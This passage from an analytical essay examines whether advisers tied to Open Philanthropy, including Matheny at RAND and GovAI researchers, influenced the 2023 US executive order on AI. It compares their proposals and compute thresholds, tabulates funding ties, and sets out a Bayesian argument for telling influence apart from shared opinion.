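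On March 8, 2023, 40 days before the list, Matheny gave the Senate proposals that overlap with ideas 3, 5 and 6. In *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, Matheny (2023) suggested that the government consider a regulatory framework for AI and requirements for tracking where high-performance computing hardware goes and what people use it for. He also wanted security and safety requirements in federal contracts for AI systems.

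Matheny was much more specific in his next appearance, on April 19, two days after Muehlhauser's list came out. Matheny (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, proposed using the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models. He also asked for know-your-customer checks at cloud companies, strong cybersecurity to prevent the theft of models, and chips that could be slowed down remotely. Six months later, Biden used the same act in his order to require reports on clusters and training runs. Muehlhauser had asked for licenses in his list and hadn't mentioned the act.

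The thresholds are similar in one case and far apart in the other. Matheny suggested 10^27 "bit operations" for training runs. Training often uses 16-bit numbers, and if each operation on such a number counts as 16 bit operations, his figure comes to

10^27 ÷ 16 ≈ 6 × 10^25 operations,

or a little over half of the order's 10^26. For clusters he suggested more than 1,000 AI chips, while the order's threshold was equivalent to about 320,000 of Nvidia's A100s. So the order didn't simply copy the testimony, but it is considerably closer to the testimony than to the list.

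In July, GovAI's Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2023) advised the White House in *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* to require risk assessments, outside scrutiny and cybersecurity standards for frontier models. They were less sure about licenses than Muehlhauser was, writing that developers might need them in the future but that it was unclear whether the next generation of models would justify them. They also suggested a register of chips, with random inspections to catch smugglers.

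Much of the advice drew on *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper published the same month. Markus Anderljung was the paper's lead author and also signed the advice, so the two shouldn't count as separate support. But the paper had other authors at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so its proposals had some support inside the companies they would bind.

How many of these people had ties to the foundation?

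| Date in 2023 | Source | Overlap with the list | Tie to Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 8 | Matheny | Tracking of hardware; security and safety in federal purchases | Had founded CSET, a grantee; RAND received a gift the next month |
| April 19 | Matheny | Reports on clusters and training; security; controls in chips | As above |
| May | Sam Altman | Licensing agency | The foundation committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017 |
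| July | *Frontier AI Regulation* | Risk assessments, outside scrutiny, security, possible licenses | Lead author worked at GovAI and was an adjunct fellow at CNAS, both grantees |
| July 7 | Schuett and colleagues | Much the same | All four authors worked at GovAI |

Every source in the table has a tie to the foundation, which weakens any claim that these sources are independent of it. The dates show that the list did not start the ideas, but the foundation could still have done so, because it had been funding the field for years. The ties also differ greatly in strength. GovAI's researchers worked for an organization that received general support from the foundation at the time. Matheny had run an intelligence research agency and served on a national commission on AI, so he could have formed his views elsewhere. A grant six years earlier explains very little about why Altman, the head of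 a company with a hit product, would ask the Senate for licenses.

The events of 2026 are a better test, because the officials had no sympathy for the foundation's program. The Trump administration, which had revoked Biden's order, began preparing tests of frontier models after Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking ability. In June it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two best models, which a network working for Anthropic's benefit would probably not have arranged. Frightening capabilities were apparently enough to move a government hostile to the program toward testing. This doesn't show that Biden's officials would have acted without RAND's advice in 2023, when the models were much weaker and the case that they were dangerous rested more on argument.

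### Evidence that would separate influence from shared opinion

A resemblance between a law and a funder's views tells us little, because people who share an opinion would produce it too. Some invented numbers make this clearer. Say that influence and shared opinion are equally likely at the start, and that a resemblance would appear 90 percent of the time under influence and 80 percent of the time under shared opinion. After someone finds a resemblance, the probability of influence is

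0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53 percent,

hardly more than before. Now say that a grantee's draft, dated before the law, contains an unusual provision that officials later adopted word for word. That might happen 30 percent of the time under influence and 1 percent of the time without it. The probability is then 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.01), or about 97 percent.

Politico reported that RAND's staff had supplied drafts for Biden's order, and in September 2024 Cruz asked Matheny to explain RAND's role in detail and to list meetings, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024). The Washington Examiner quotes Matheny telling an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and an executive action due the following week. This remark is the most direct evidence in the dispute. An official's account of what the analyses changed would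 be stronger evidence, since the head of a research organization has reason to tell his staff that their work matters.

But proof that RAND influenced the order would establish only half of the strict charge. The other half is about what the foundation wanted from RAND, and establishing it would require the correspondence about the grants. A message asking for work on a particular reporting rule would support the charge. The published descriptions of the 2023 gifts are evidence against it, because they left the spending to Matheny's discretion.

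Congress is harder to investigate because the Freedom of Information Act, which produced the documents about Buchanan, doesn't apply to congressional offices. Outsiders would have to rely on former staff to say who wrote what. Horizon's records might allow a different test. Most of its fellows receive several offers, so every year some offices try to get a fellow and fail. These could be compared with the offices that succeeded, since both wanted an AI specialist. If the offices with fellows later sponsored noticeably different AI bills, the fellows would be a likely reason, although fellows may prefer offices that are already more active. With only 15 congressional placements by 2025, the comparison would be rough.
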